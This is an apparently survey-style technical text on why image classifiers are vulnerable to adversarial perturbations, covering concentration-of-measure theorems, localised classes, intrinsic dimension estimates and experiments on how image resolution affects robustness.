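Inputs with independent coordinates are one such family if distance is the share of coordinates that the attacker changes. Each coordinate can have any distribution. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1%. With 10,000 coordinates, changing 304 of them is enough to reach an error from at least 99% of inputs. With a million coordinates, changing 3,035 is enough. The number of changes grows tenfold, but their share of the input falls from 3% to 0.3%. This theorem shows only that such errors exist, though *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that in some concentrated spaces an attacker can also find them in polynomial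 time.

Mahloujifar and colleagues applied the same reasoning to poisoning by treating a training set as one point whose n coordinates are the training examples. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm has a 1% chance of producing a model that fails on a particular input. With 50,000 training examples, an attacker who sees them all can raise that chance to at least 99% by replacing at most 679 of them with other, correctly labelled examples. The dimension here is n, the number of examples, not d or p. The proof gives no bound on the computation needed to choose the replacements.

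### Images from a smooth generator

The pixels of a photograph are far from independent. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, allowed for this by assuming that images come from a generator, a function that turns a latent vector of k independent Gaussian numbers into an image. They also assumed that the generator is smooth. In the simplest case, moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. The dimension in their theorem is k, not the number of pixels.

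Any classifier of images also divides the latent vectors into classes. By Gaussian isoperimetry, a short move from most latent vectors leads to a different class, and smoothness ensures that the image changes only a little as well. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images within distance η of one with a different label is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. Whether 2L is small depends on the length of the images. If they are scaled to have the same average length as the latent vectors, about √k, and L = 1, then a change of 2L is 20% of the average image's length when k is 100 and 2% when k is 10,000.

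The theorem is tightest for a classifier whose boundary is flat in the latent space. A classifier that breaks the latent space into many pieces, like a checkerboard, is more fragile. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers share adversarial examples. If the two disagree on a fraction δ of images, a single change fools both on at least the fraction of images guaranteed by the original bound, minus 2δ. This helps explain why attacks built on a substitute model can work on the target.

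To compare the theorem with real networks, they trained generators with k = 100 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table shows how large a change is enough to alter the label of a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the average image length. The theorem's figure is an upper limit on any classifier's robustness.

| Data and network | Limit from the theorem | Measured, staying among generated images | Measured, any change |
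|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 10% | 0.83% | 0.2% |

Even the adversarially trained network fails under changes 50 times smaller than the theorem's limit. Part of the gap comes from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. Fawzi and colleagues also measured changes to the latent vector, which removes smoothness from the calculation. The limit was then 1.6% for both SVHN and CIFAR-10, while the measured figures were 0.66% for ResNet-101 on SVHN and 0.36% with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Concentration in a 100-dimensional latent space therefore accounts for only some of the fragility of these networks.

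The theorem uses the changed-prediction definition and applies to any way of labelling images, including a person's. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are not fooled by small changes, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. At k = 100, the limits are loose enough to avoid this conflict. The researchers also note that their bounds concern the norm of a change, not whether people can perceive it, which is much harder to quantify.

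### Classes of bounded density in the cube

Shafahi and colleagues worked directly with pixels between 0 and 1, so that an image is a point in the unit cube. They assumed that the probability density of each class never exceeds some number U. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. With probability at least

1 − U · (1 − Φ(ε√(2π))),

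either the classifier gets the image wrong or there is a point within Euclidean distance ε to which it gives a different label.

At ε = 2 and U = 1, the probability that neither outcome occurs is at most 1 − Φ(5.01), or about 3 in 10 million. Geometrically, if a class region fills less than half of the cube, the part more than 2 from its boundary takes up less than 3 ten-millionths of the cube. A distance of 2 is short compared with the distance between two random points in the cube, which is about 22.6 at d = 3,072.

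However, a density bound of 1 is an extreme case, because the images of the class must then be spread evenly over the whole cube. The classifier assigns at least half of the cube to other classes, so it gets at least half of these images wrong without any attack. In a more natural example, two classes each fill one half of the cube evenly, so their density is 2 and the figure rises to about 5 in 10 million. A classifier can then be perfect, but the theorem still applies because Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition.

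The guarantee weakens quickly if the data fill less of the cube. If a class fills a smaller cube with sides of 0.9, its density at d = 3,072 is 0.9^(−3,072), or about 10^140, and the theorem gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 10. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for localised data, which lie mostly inside a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with d.

Shafahi and colleagues discuss several other ways a classifier might resist attack despite the theorem. It could label only a small part of the cube and answer "don't know" elsewhere, although an attacker could still push images into the unlabeled part. Compressing images before classifying them might help if it removes dimensions without making the classes denser or reducing accuracy. An attacker might also need too much computation to find the nearby error.

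### What shrinks as the dimension grows

The dimension d does not appear in the bound for the cube. A distance of 2 is enough for both small and large images, but the scale people compare it to changes with the size of the image.

| d | Typical distance between random points | 2 as a share of that distance | Change per coordinate if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 11.4 | 17.5% | 18.2/255 |
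| 3,072 | 22.6 | 8.8% | 9.2/255 |
| 150,528 | 158.4 | 1.3% | 1.3/255 |

Mahloujifar and colleagues make the same point about their own results. The factor of 1/√d in their theorem comes from scaling each space so that typical distances stay near 1, which for the cube means dividing every distance by √d. Similarly, the coordinates of a typical point on a sphere of radius 1 shrink like 1/√d. On a sphere of radius √d, where coordinates are about 1 in size, an error rate of 0.1% puts errors about 3.09 from a typical point in any high dimension. This matches the theorems about random networks, in which an input of length √d needs a step of length about 1.

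The table's last column assumes that the attacker can spread the change evenly, which depends on the classifier. Consider two rules for dividing uniformly random images into two classes:

- A rule that compares the average brightness with 1/2 puts a typical image about 0.29 from the boundary in Euclidean distance, whatever d is. The attacker can spread that change over all coordinates. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and d = 3,072, the attacker can change the label of all but about 2 images in a billion.
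- A rule that compares a single coordinate with 1/2 puts every image within 0.5 of the boundary, so it is also fragile in Euclidean distance. But the attacker has to make the whole change in that one coordinate. The limit of 8/255 is enough for only 6.3% of images, and this figure is the same at every d.

Shafahi and colleagues found that their theorem is weak for ℓ∞ changes, and that no general theorem for the cube could be much stronger.

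The conclusion about accuracy still holds after this correction. If data are spread over a concentrated space, a low error rate does not keep errors far away in Euclidean distance, for any model. The conclusion about dimension holds in a narrower form. As d rises, the distance to an error shrinks relative to the distance between inputs, and the average change per coordinate also shrinks. Under these theorems, a larger d does not help an attacker with a fixed Euclidean budget. How much it helps an attacker with a fixed ℓ∞ budget depends on how many coordinates the classifier uses. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the limits depend on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

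### Restatements from 2026

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) treats the geometric argument more cautiously. Zhao restates the expansion of sets on the sphere and the limit for concentric spheres, and calls the result a warning about geometry. Zhao notes that real images are not uniformly distributed on a sphere and that human perception is not exactly a norm, and thinks geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

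*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) replaces the uniform space with a curved surface of intrinsic dimension m on which the data lie. A data point's escape energy is the smallest change that takes it to the decision boundary, and the vulnerable share at budget ε is the probability that a data point's escape energy is at most ε. Huang proves that, under regularity assumptions, when the budget rises slightly from ε to ε + t, each contributing part of the surface adds to this share an amount proportional, up to constant factors, to t^γ, where γ = (m − s)/β. Here s is the number of directions in which the escape energy is locally flat, and β describes how steeply it rises in the others.

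Ordinarily, an existing vulnerable region advances along a front, so s is m − 1, β is 1, and the added share is proportional to t. A new vulnerable region can also start from a single point, with the escape energy rising at a steady rate in every direction. In that case s is 0 and γ equals m. On a 20-dimensional surface, the new region grows like t^20, so at first it contains almost no data, and a test on random inputs would be very unlikely to detect it. Unlike the 2018 theorems, this theorem sets no limit on how robust a classifier can be, and its exponent depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data instead of the number of pixels.

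## Whether real images meet the assumptions, and whether larger images are easier to fool

The concentration theorems apply only if inputs are spread smoothly over a high-dimensional space, and photographs may not be spread that way. Since 2018, researchers have worked out what follows if each class occupies a tiny region, estimated how concentrated real images are, and attacked the same pictures at several sizes to test whether larger ones are easier to fool.

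### Localised classes

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) studied localised classes. A class is localised if some set holds at least 1 − δ of its probability and has a volume of at most C · exp(−ad), for a constant C and a positive rate a. Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", but this differs from concentration of measure.

One of their examples uses a sphere of radius 1. Points in the first class surround a single center, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. When the dimension d is large, the first class occupies a tiny share of the surface. Its density has no upper limit, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee adversarial examples. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the two classes. An attacker who can move a point by 0.02 fools this classifier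 on a fifth of the first class and almost none of the second.

Pal and colleagues proved that localisation is necessary for robustness when inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. If a classifier has a robust error of at most δ against changes of Euclidean length ε, then for at least one class, at least 1 − δ of the images lie ε or more inside the region that the classifier assigns to that class. That inner part makes up at most (1 − ε)^d of the region's volume, which is less than 10^(−140) when ε is 0.1 and d is 3,072.

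The proof assumes that the data stay more than ε away from the edge of the ball, and much of the result follows from this assumption alone. Data at least 0.1 from the edge lie in a ball of radius 0.9, which has less than 10^(−140) of the full volume. The theorem also shows that the set is tiny even compared with the region assigned to the class.

Localisation does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set, where no classifier could tell them apart. Data are strongly localised if they are localised and at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the sets that hold the other classes. Pal and colleagues proved that some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This classifier gives a class's label to every input within ε of that class's set, except inputs that are also within ε of another class's set. The proof uses the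 gaps between classes but not their volumes, and it does not give a method for learning the classifier from examples.

In their example of strong localisation, the data lie in a cube where each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. One class is spread evenly over a thin slab around x₁ = 0, and the other over a thin slab around x₂ = 0. The slabs cross, but few points in either are near the crossing. If both slabs have thickness t, the robust error is at most t/2 + 2ε in any dimension, or about 2% when ε is 0.01 and t is negligible. The classes count as localised only if t shrinks exponentially as the dimension d grows, but the error stays low for any small t. The necessity theorem does not rule this out, because the slabs extend to the edge of the cube.

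### Copying pixels

Shafahi and colleagues isolated the effect of the dimension d by replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b by b block of copies. This multiplies d by b² and every Euclidean distance between images by b. They proved that the limits on robustness also grow by a factor of b. Every classifier of the small digits has adversarial examples within ε for a given share of images if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits has them within bε for the same share.

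An attacker can copy a change to a small image into the blocks of the large one, which makes the change b times as long. A defender can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for small digits. Averaging shortens any change by a factor of at least b, so the attacker needs a change at least b times as long as on the small image. The attacker therefore needs the same mean squared change per pixel at both sizes.

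Ordinarily trained classifiers were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits than on the originals, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found with enlarged CIFAR-10 images. After adversarial training, the results matched the theorem. Each doubling of the image's sides, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, doubled the length of the change needed to fool the classifier.

How easily a classifier could be fooled depended more on the content of the images than on their dimension. A 56-by-56-pixel digit has 3,136 coordinates and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and both data sets have ten classes, but CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images. They argue that neighbouring pixels in these images are less correlated, so the images spread over more of the cube.

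### How concentrated small images are

To estimate concentration from a sample of images, researchers look for a set that contains a given share of the sample, such as 5%, with as few other images as possible within distance ε of it. If a classifier were wrong on exactly that set, an attacker changing an image by at most ε could cause an error only by starting from an image in the set or one of the few near it.

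Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, drew boxes around dense clusters of images and used everything outside the boxes as the error set. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces instead, looking for directions in which the images vary widely. They checked both methods on Gaussian data with 784 coordinates, where the correct answer is 25.95%. The half-spaces gave 26.4% and the boxes 89.8%. On images, the two methods gave these results:

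| Images and ℓ∞ limit | Share in the error set | Share within reach of it, boxes | Share within reach of it, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5–6% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | about 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

A better search could only lower these figures. On CIFAR-10, a leading adversarially trained network of the time did much worse, misclassifying 12.7% of unaltered images and 53% under attack at 8/255. For an error set slightly larger than 12.7%, Mahloujifar and colleagues found that only 29% of images need to lie within 8/255 of the set. On MNIST, the network's error under attack was 10.7%, and the estimate was 8.3%. Prescott and colleagues, whose estimates were lower, concluded that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these data sets.

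However, trained classifiers may never have such an error set. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, give the example of two Gaussian classes on either side of a boundary. The error set with the fewest neighbours is a half-space at the far end of one class, where inputs are easiest to classify, but real classifiers tend to fail near the boundary.

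Zhang and Evans therefore required the error set to contain images whose labels people dispute. They scored each image by subtracting the share of people who chose the official label from 1, then adding the share who chose the most popular alternative. If an image's official label is "cat", and 60% of people choose "cat" and 30% choose "dog", the score is 0.7. The images that the best CIFAR-10 classifiers got wrong had much higher scores than random images. With this requirement, the highest attainable robust accuracy was much lower than earlier estimates. But the new limit holds only for classifiers that fail on ambiguous images.

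### Localisation at higher resolution

All of these estimates come from small images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, studied the same pictures at several resolutions, using three data sets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food.
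- ResynthDB has 17,411 images from ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each image.

To measure localisation, they drew a box around the images of each class, with sides along the class's principal components, the perpendicular directions that best account for its variation. For each box they calculated the exponent λ = −ln(volume)/d, which corresponds to the rate a in the definition of localisation. The average λ over classes rose with resolution on all three data sets.

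| Data set | 32 pixels a side | 48 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

The geometric mean of a box's sides is exp(−λ), which fell from about 0.45 to 0.05 on VegSeed. The box's volume would shrink exponentially with d even if λ stayed constant, but λ also grew.

Part of the growth probably comes from a shortage of images. A box has no volume unless there are more images than coordinates, and a 96-pixel image has 27,648 coordinates. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class. With barely more images than coordinates, some sides of the box come out too short. For independent Gaussian data, this error would add about 0.4 to the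 exponent at 96 pixels and almost nothing at 32. The measured rise on VegSeed was 2.1, so an error of that size would not explain most of it. However, variants of the same few photographs are far from independent, which could make the error larger.

Even the lowest average exponent leaves the inevitability bound for the cube without force. If a class fits in a box, its density must somewhere be at least 1 divided by the box's volume, or exp(λd). For an attacker who can make a mean squared change of m per coordinate, the guaranteed share of vulnerable images then becomes at most

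1 − exp(−d(πm − λ)) / (2π√(dm)).

In high dimensions this bound is below zero unless m is close to λ/π or larger. With λ = 0.80, λ/π is about 0.25, and a mean squared change of 0.25 is enough to turn any image a uniform mid-grey. The changes that fooled the networks in the study were typically between 10^(−6) and 10^(−4), so the bound gives no useful information about these images. This does not make them safe, because localisation is only a necessary condition for robustness, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues regard assessing the separation of real image classes as generally intractable.

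### Attacks on the same images at four sizes

They then attacked networks directly, using images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, shrunk from larger originals. Each combination of data set and image size had 16 networks, for a total of 192. The networks used four designs: MobileNet, ResNet-50, EfficientNet, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They tested each design without a defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoising step.

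For each network, the researchers tuned a gradient attack to find the smallest change that would make the network misclassify each image it normally classified correctly. They recorded the mean squared change that was enough to cause errors on 90% of those images. For nearly every network, this value fell as images grew. From 64 to 400 pixels, the value for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor ranging from about 6 on Food-30 to over 20 on ResynthDB.

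Mean squared change is an average over an image's d coordinates, and d grows by a factor of 39 between these sizes, from 12,288 to 480,000. The total Euclidean length of a change is the square root of the product of d and the mean squared change. The most robust networks became harder to fool, measured by total length, as the images got larger.

| Data set | Mean squared change, 64 to 400 pixels | Fall | Euclidean length, 64 to 400 pixels | Rise |
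|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 times | 2.9 to 4.6 | 1.6 times |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 times | 2.0 to 5.2 | 2.6 times |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 times | 0.93 to 1.22 | 1.3 times |

The results lie between two theoretical cases. In the first, an image grows by copying its pixels, and a defender can keep the mean squared change constant. At this ratio of sizes, the Euclidean length would then rise by a factor of 6.25. In the second, the network has random weights and the Euclidean length stays roughly constant, so the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39.

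Some individual networks did worse than the random case. On ResynthDB, the mean squared change fell by a factor of more than 39 for seven of the 16 combinations of design and defence. Fooling these networks took less total change at 400 pixels than at 64, so they became easier to fool by both measures.

For an attacker who wants to avoid notice, the change per coordinate matters more than the total length of the change, because a viewer sees the brightness of each part of the picture. On Food-30, the typical change per coordinate fell from 4.5 to 1.9 of the 255 brightness steps, and on ResynthDB it fell from 2.2 to 0.4. Ordinary image files store whole steps, so an attacker who has to save the picture cannot change every value by 0.4. The attacker could instead change a fifth of the values by one step each, which would give the same mean squared change. Total length matters more when a defender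 has proved that no change up to a fixed Euclidean length can alter the answer.

### Attacks aimed at a chosen class

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the network to give one particular wrong answer, whose region may fill far less than half of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that this adds little difficulty in high dimensions if every class's region fills at least some fixed share V₀ of the cube. Expanding such a region by a distance of √(ln(1/V₀)/π) makes it cover at least half of the cube. With 30 equal regions, that distance is about 1.04, whatever d is. If the allowed mean squared change stays fixed, the Euclidean distance the attacker can move an image grows like √d, so the extra distance becomes relatively negligible. This theorem also requires each class to have a bounded density, so the localisation measurements undermine its application to real images too.

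In the experiments, targeted attacks required larger changes than untargeted ones but were practical for every pair of classes. On Food-30, they needed on average 3.6 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. As image size increased, the ratio also fell on VegSeed, from 3.8 to about 2.3. On ResynthDB it fell at first and then rose to 3.9, slightly above its starting value. At 400 pixels, reaching the hardest target class took 3.2 to 6.5 times the untargeted change, depending on the data set.

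### Why the larger images were easier to fool

The mean squared change needed to fool a classifier does not have to fall as images get larger. A classifier of 256-pixel images could average each 4 by 4 block and pass the result to a 64-pixel network. By the argument about copied pixels, an attacker would need at least as large a mean squared change as it takes to fool the small network. This classifier would lose fine detail, however, and networks for larger images usually made fewer errors before any attack, so those networks could have higher robust accuracy at very small attack budgets.

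Shrinking an image does not stop an attacker who plans for it. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) tested models that examine an image through a series of low-resolution glimpses. The attacker's changes lost some of their effect if they were designed for the full-size image and the model then shrank that image, but changes designed at the model's own resolution were more effective.

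The number of inputs to the network cannot be the whole explanation either. The CLIP-based models resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so their network has the same number of inputs whatever the picture's original size. Without a defence, the mean squared change that fooled them still fell as the pictures got larger, by a factor of 6.5 on Food-30 and 26 on ResynthDB. Sharper pictures may have led the classifier to rely on finer and more fragile details.

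The training procedure could also have contributed. During adversarial training, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used up to 200 attack steps of size 0.01 at every resolution and stopped as soon as the network made a mistake. If each step had a Euclidean length of 0.01, as is usual for this attack, no training image moved a distance of more than 2 from the original. The mean squared change would then have been at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ for images 64 pixels wide and 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ for images 400 pixels wide, so the networks for larger images would have trained against fainter attacks.

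The number of training images also stayed fixed, at 3,600 for VegSeed, while d grew to 480,000. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, varied the amount of training data on three sets of small images, adding artificial images once the real ones ran out. As the data grew, robustness first got worse, then improved until almost no attack succeeded. But by then the networks had become so confident that their gradients had almost vanished. A gradient attack can then fail even if there are errors nearby, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

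Sun and colleagues also resized MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images. Under most attacks, robustness first rose with image size and then fell. They suggest that networks overfit very small images, since accuracy on unaltered images also dropped at those sizes. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) reports the same trend as the 2026 study, using much more detailed photographs. Networks trained to tell dogs from churches became more vulnerable as the images grew from 64 to 128 to 320 pixels a side, although the estimated intrinsic dimension did not change.

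A larger image can also give the defender more evidence of an attack. In *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024), a detector distinguished attacked photographs from clean ones with 93.2% accuracy at 224 pixels a side and 98.0% at 512, with changes to each coordinate limited to 1/255 at both sizes. Many earlier detectors have failed against attackers who designed their changes to evade detection, so this advantage may not last against such attackers.

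### Human vision as evidence

People recognise photographs accurately, and faint changes rarely alter what they see. Pal and colleagues take this as evidence that robust image classification is possible. In their example, a change of Euclidean length 0.1 to a photograph of a dog is unlikely to turn it into a photograph of a cat. Photographs that people confidently call dogs should therefore lie apart from those they confidently call cats, as the sufficiency theorem requires.

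For pictures that people label, this is partly true by definition. Human judgement determines the correct labels, so a classifier that always matched it would withstand any change too faint to affect that judgement. This is a good reason to think that robust classifiers exist for such tasks, but a weaker reason to expect training to find one, because the sets of dog and cat photographs may be extremely complicated. Pal and colleagues accept that finding a classifier that robustly separates such sets could be computationally hard.

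Researchers have also tested human robustness less severely than that of networks, because an attacker with a copy of a network can compute its gradient at any input, and nobody can do this for a person's visual system. Pal and colleagues describe human robustness as very good but imperfect, and the disputed CIFAR-10 labels show that people sometimes disagree even about unaltered pictures.

The argument applies only to labels that come from human perception. In ResynthDB, the correct label is the generator that made the image, and the evidence for it may be traces too faint for a person to see. An attacker might remove them without visibly changing the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that reliance on such weak cues may explain why the mean squared change fell furthest on that data set.

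## Intrinsic dimension and the directions that leave the data

The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a manifold whose dimension m, called the intrinsic dimension, is far smaller than the input dimension d. A manifold is a set that looks flat at close range, as the surface of the Earth does. Moving a lamp around a face changes thousands of pixel values in a photograph, but the lamp's position determines all of the changes. If photographs in general behave like this, most of the other d − m directions lead to images that no camera would take. The training data do not show how to classify such images, and some researchers regard this as a main source of adversarial examples.

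### Three measures of intrinsic dimension

Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension of its own, because a winding curve can pass through all of them. Intrinsic dimension is a property of the distribution the points were drawn from, and every method of estimating it needs assumptions about that distribution.

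The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁ to λ_d of the data along their principal components:

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

If the data vary equally in m directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is m. It does not account for curvature, so it is 2 for points spread around a circle, even though one number is enough to specify a position on the circle. It also gives little weight to faint variation, so ten directions with a variance of 1 and 3,062 with a variance of 0.001 give a ratio of about 17.

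Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimate in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). For each point, they divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the density is roughly constant nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that extends to the second, so the chance that the ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−m), where m is the intrinsic dimension. For example, the ratio exceeds 1.1 for 83% of points in two dimensions and 15% in 20. The estimate is the value of m that best fits the observed ratios.

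Outliers can distort this fit. On a 20-dimensional data set with many extreme values, the method gave an estimate of 6.05. When Facco and colleagues dropped the tenth of the points with the largest ratios, the estimate rose to 22.16. The estimate also depends on the number of points. They added faint noise in 20 directions to points on a flat plane. With about 1,000 points the estimate was 2, but it rose as they added more points, because neighbours were then close enough for the noise to matter.

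Local intrinsic dimensionality measures the dimension of the data around a single point x. If F(r) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x, the local intrinsic dimensionality is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. When F grows like r^m, the limit is m. A common estimate is the reciprocal of the average of log(T_k/T_j) over j from 1 to k − 1, where T_j is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour.

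Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, combined such estimates over whole data sets. Depending on k, they obtained 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at 150,528 coordinates per image. To check the method, they used an image generator and limited how many of its input numbers could vary, which sets an upper limit on the true dimension. With 10,000 pictures of one breed of dog and k = 10, they found:

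| Numbers free to vary | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 11.1 | 18.2 | 27.1 | 32.1 | 31.7 |

The first two estimates are too high, and the method cannot distinguish 64 dimensions from 128. Other methods gave estimates of 7, 11 and 96 for CIFAR-10. Adding independent noise in 256 directions to CIFAR-10 raised the estimate only from 13 to 20 at k = 3, and from 21 to 28 at k = 5. Real images could therefore vary slightly in hundreds of directions that these estimates do not reflect. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) also found that most methods underestimate the dimension when it is high.

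### Right on the data and wrong beside them

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) assumes that each class lies on its own manifold. An attacker can move any point on a manifold by up to ε, so a robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around it. A classifier can be right everywhere on an m-dimensional manifold and still be wrong in much of the tube, which extends in all d dimensions of the input space. Each increase in the codimension, d − m, adds a direction off the manifold in which the classifier can go wrong.

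Their simplest example has two flat, parallel sheets of data, one for each class. The last coordinate is 0 on the first sheet and 2 on the second. Each sheet extends along m other coordinates, and the remaining d − m − 1 coordinates are always 0. A classifier that checks whether the last coordinate exceeds 1 is robust to any change shorter than 1, which is the best possible for sheets that are 2 apart.

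Now suppose a linear classifier also gives each unused coordinate a weight of 0.3. It still classifies all the data correctly, because those coordinates are always 0 in the data. But with u unused coordinates, the distance from the data to the decision boundary is 1/√(1 + 0.09u), which is 0.32 for 100 unused coordinates and 0.10 for 1,000. Gradient descent on the training data never changes these weights, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to its coordinate, which is 0. They stay at their random starting values unless the defender adds a penalty for large weights. If the starting values shrink like 1/√d, as is standard, the distance levels off as d grows instead of falling toward zero.

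Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found similar behavior in neural networks trained on two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3. They placed the circles in spaces of increasing dimension and trained networks on 1,000 points from each circle. Robustness fell steadily as codimension rose, although the data stayed the same. The attacks mostly pointed away from the circles. At codimension 1, 88% of them were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with about 11% of random directions. At codimension 500 the figure was 93%, but almost every random direction is also that close to perpendicular in such a space, so we can infer little about the networks from it.

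### How many examples it takes to cover the tube

Adversarial training corrects the model inside a ball around each training example. If the balls have the same radius as the tube, they cover very little of it in high codimension. A point at the outer edge of the tube is inside a ball only if a training example lies directly beneath it, and nearly all of the tube's volume is close to that edge. For a flat sheet with m-dimensional volume V, measured in units of the radius, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that covering the tube takes at least

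V · Γ(d/2 + 1) / (π^(m/2) · Γ((d − m)/2 + 1))

balls, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. This grows roughly like V · ((d − m)/2π)^(m/2).

A grid of 225 balls of radius 1 covers a two-dimensional sheet with sides of length 20, whatever d is. Covering the tube around the sheet takes at least 191 balls when d is 3 and at least about 196,000 when d is 3,072. For a 20-dimensional sheet with sides of length 1, the lower bound for the tube is nearly 10^27 when d is 3,072.

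These numbers depend on the tube being as wide as the balls. If the defender trains with balls of radius 1 but needs robustness only up to some smaller ε, every point on the sheet only needs to lie within √(1 − ε²) of a training example. The number of examples needed then depends on m, not d. The theorem also assumes that a model may do anything outside the balls, but a real network usually generalizes some distance beyond them.

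In practice, adversarial training struggled on the sheets. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on 450 examples, with attacks of length up to 1, and still found adversarial examples at shorter distances. Those distances shrank as codimension rose. Training on 6,498 examples helped, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, was perfectly robust with 450.

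High codimension does not hurt the nearest-neighbour classifier here because a step into the unused coordinates adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training example, so the order of the neighbours stays the same. On MNIST, the classifier kept 78% accuracy under attacks that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%. However, those attacks targeted the network, and a different attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled the classifier.

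### Nearest neighbours when the intrinsic dimension is high

An attacker can also move along the data. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, studied an attacker who picks a training example z with the desired label and moves the input x straight toward it. Suppose z is the k-th nearest neighbour of x. They prove that, with enough data, z becomes the nearest neighbour once the attacker has covered slightly more than a fraction

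1 − (2k)^(−2/m)

of the distance, where m is the local intrinsic dimensionality at x. More precisely, the expected number of training examples as close as z falls to one or fewer. The theorem applies when the fraction is below one half and the local dimensionality varies continuously around x.

| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Share of the distance to the 100th neighbour |
|---|---|
| 20 | 41% |
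| 50 | 19% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% |

In high dimensions, the 100th nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than the nearest. If the number of neighbours within distance r grows like r^m, the ratio of the two distances is about 100^(1/m), or 1.05 when m is 100. The directions to different neighbours are also nearly perpendicular, so a step toward one of them brings the attacker no closer to the others. A short step is therefore enough to change their order by distance.

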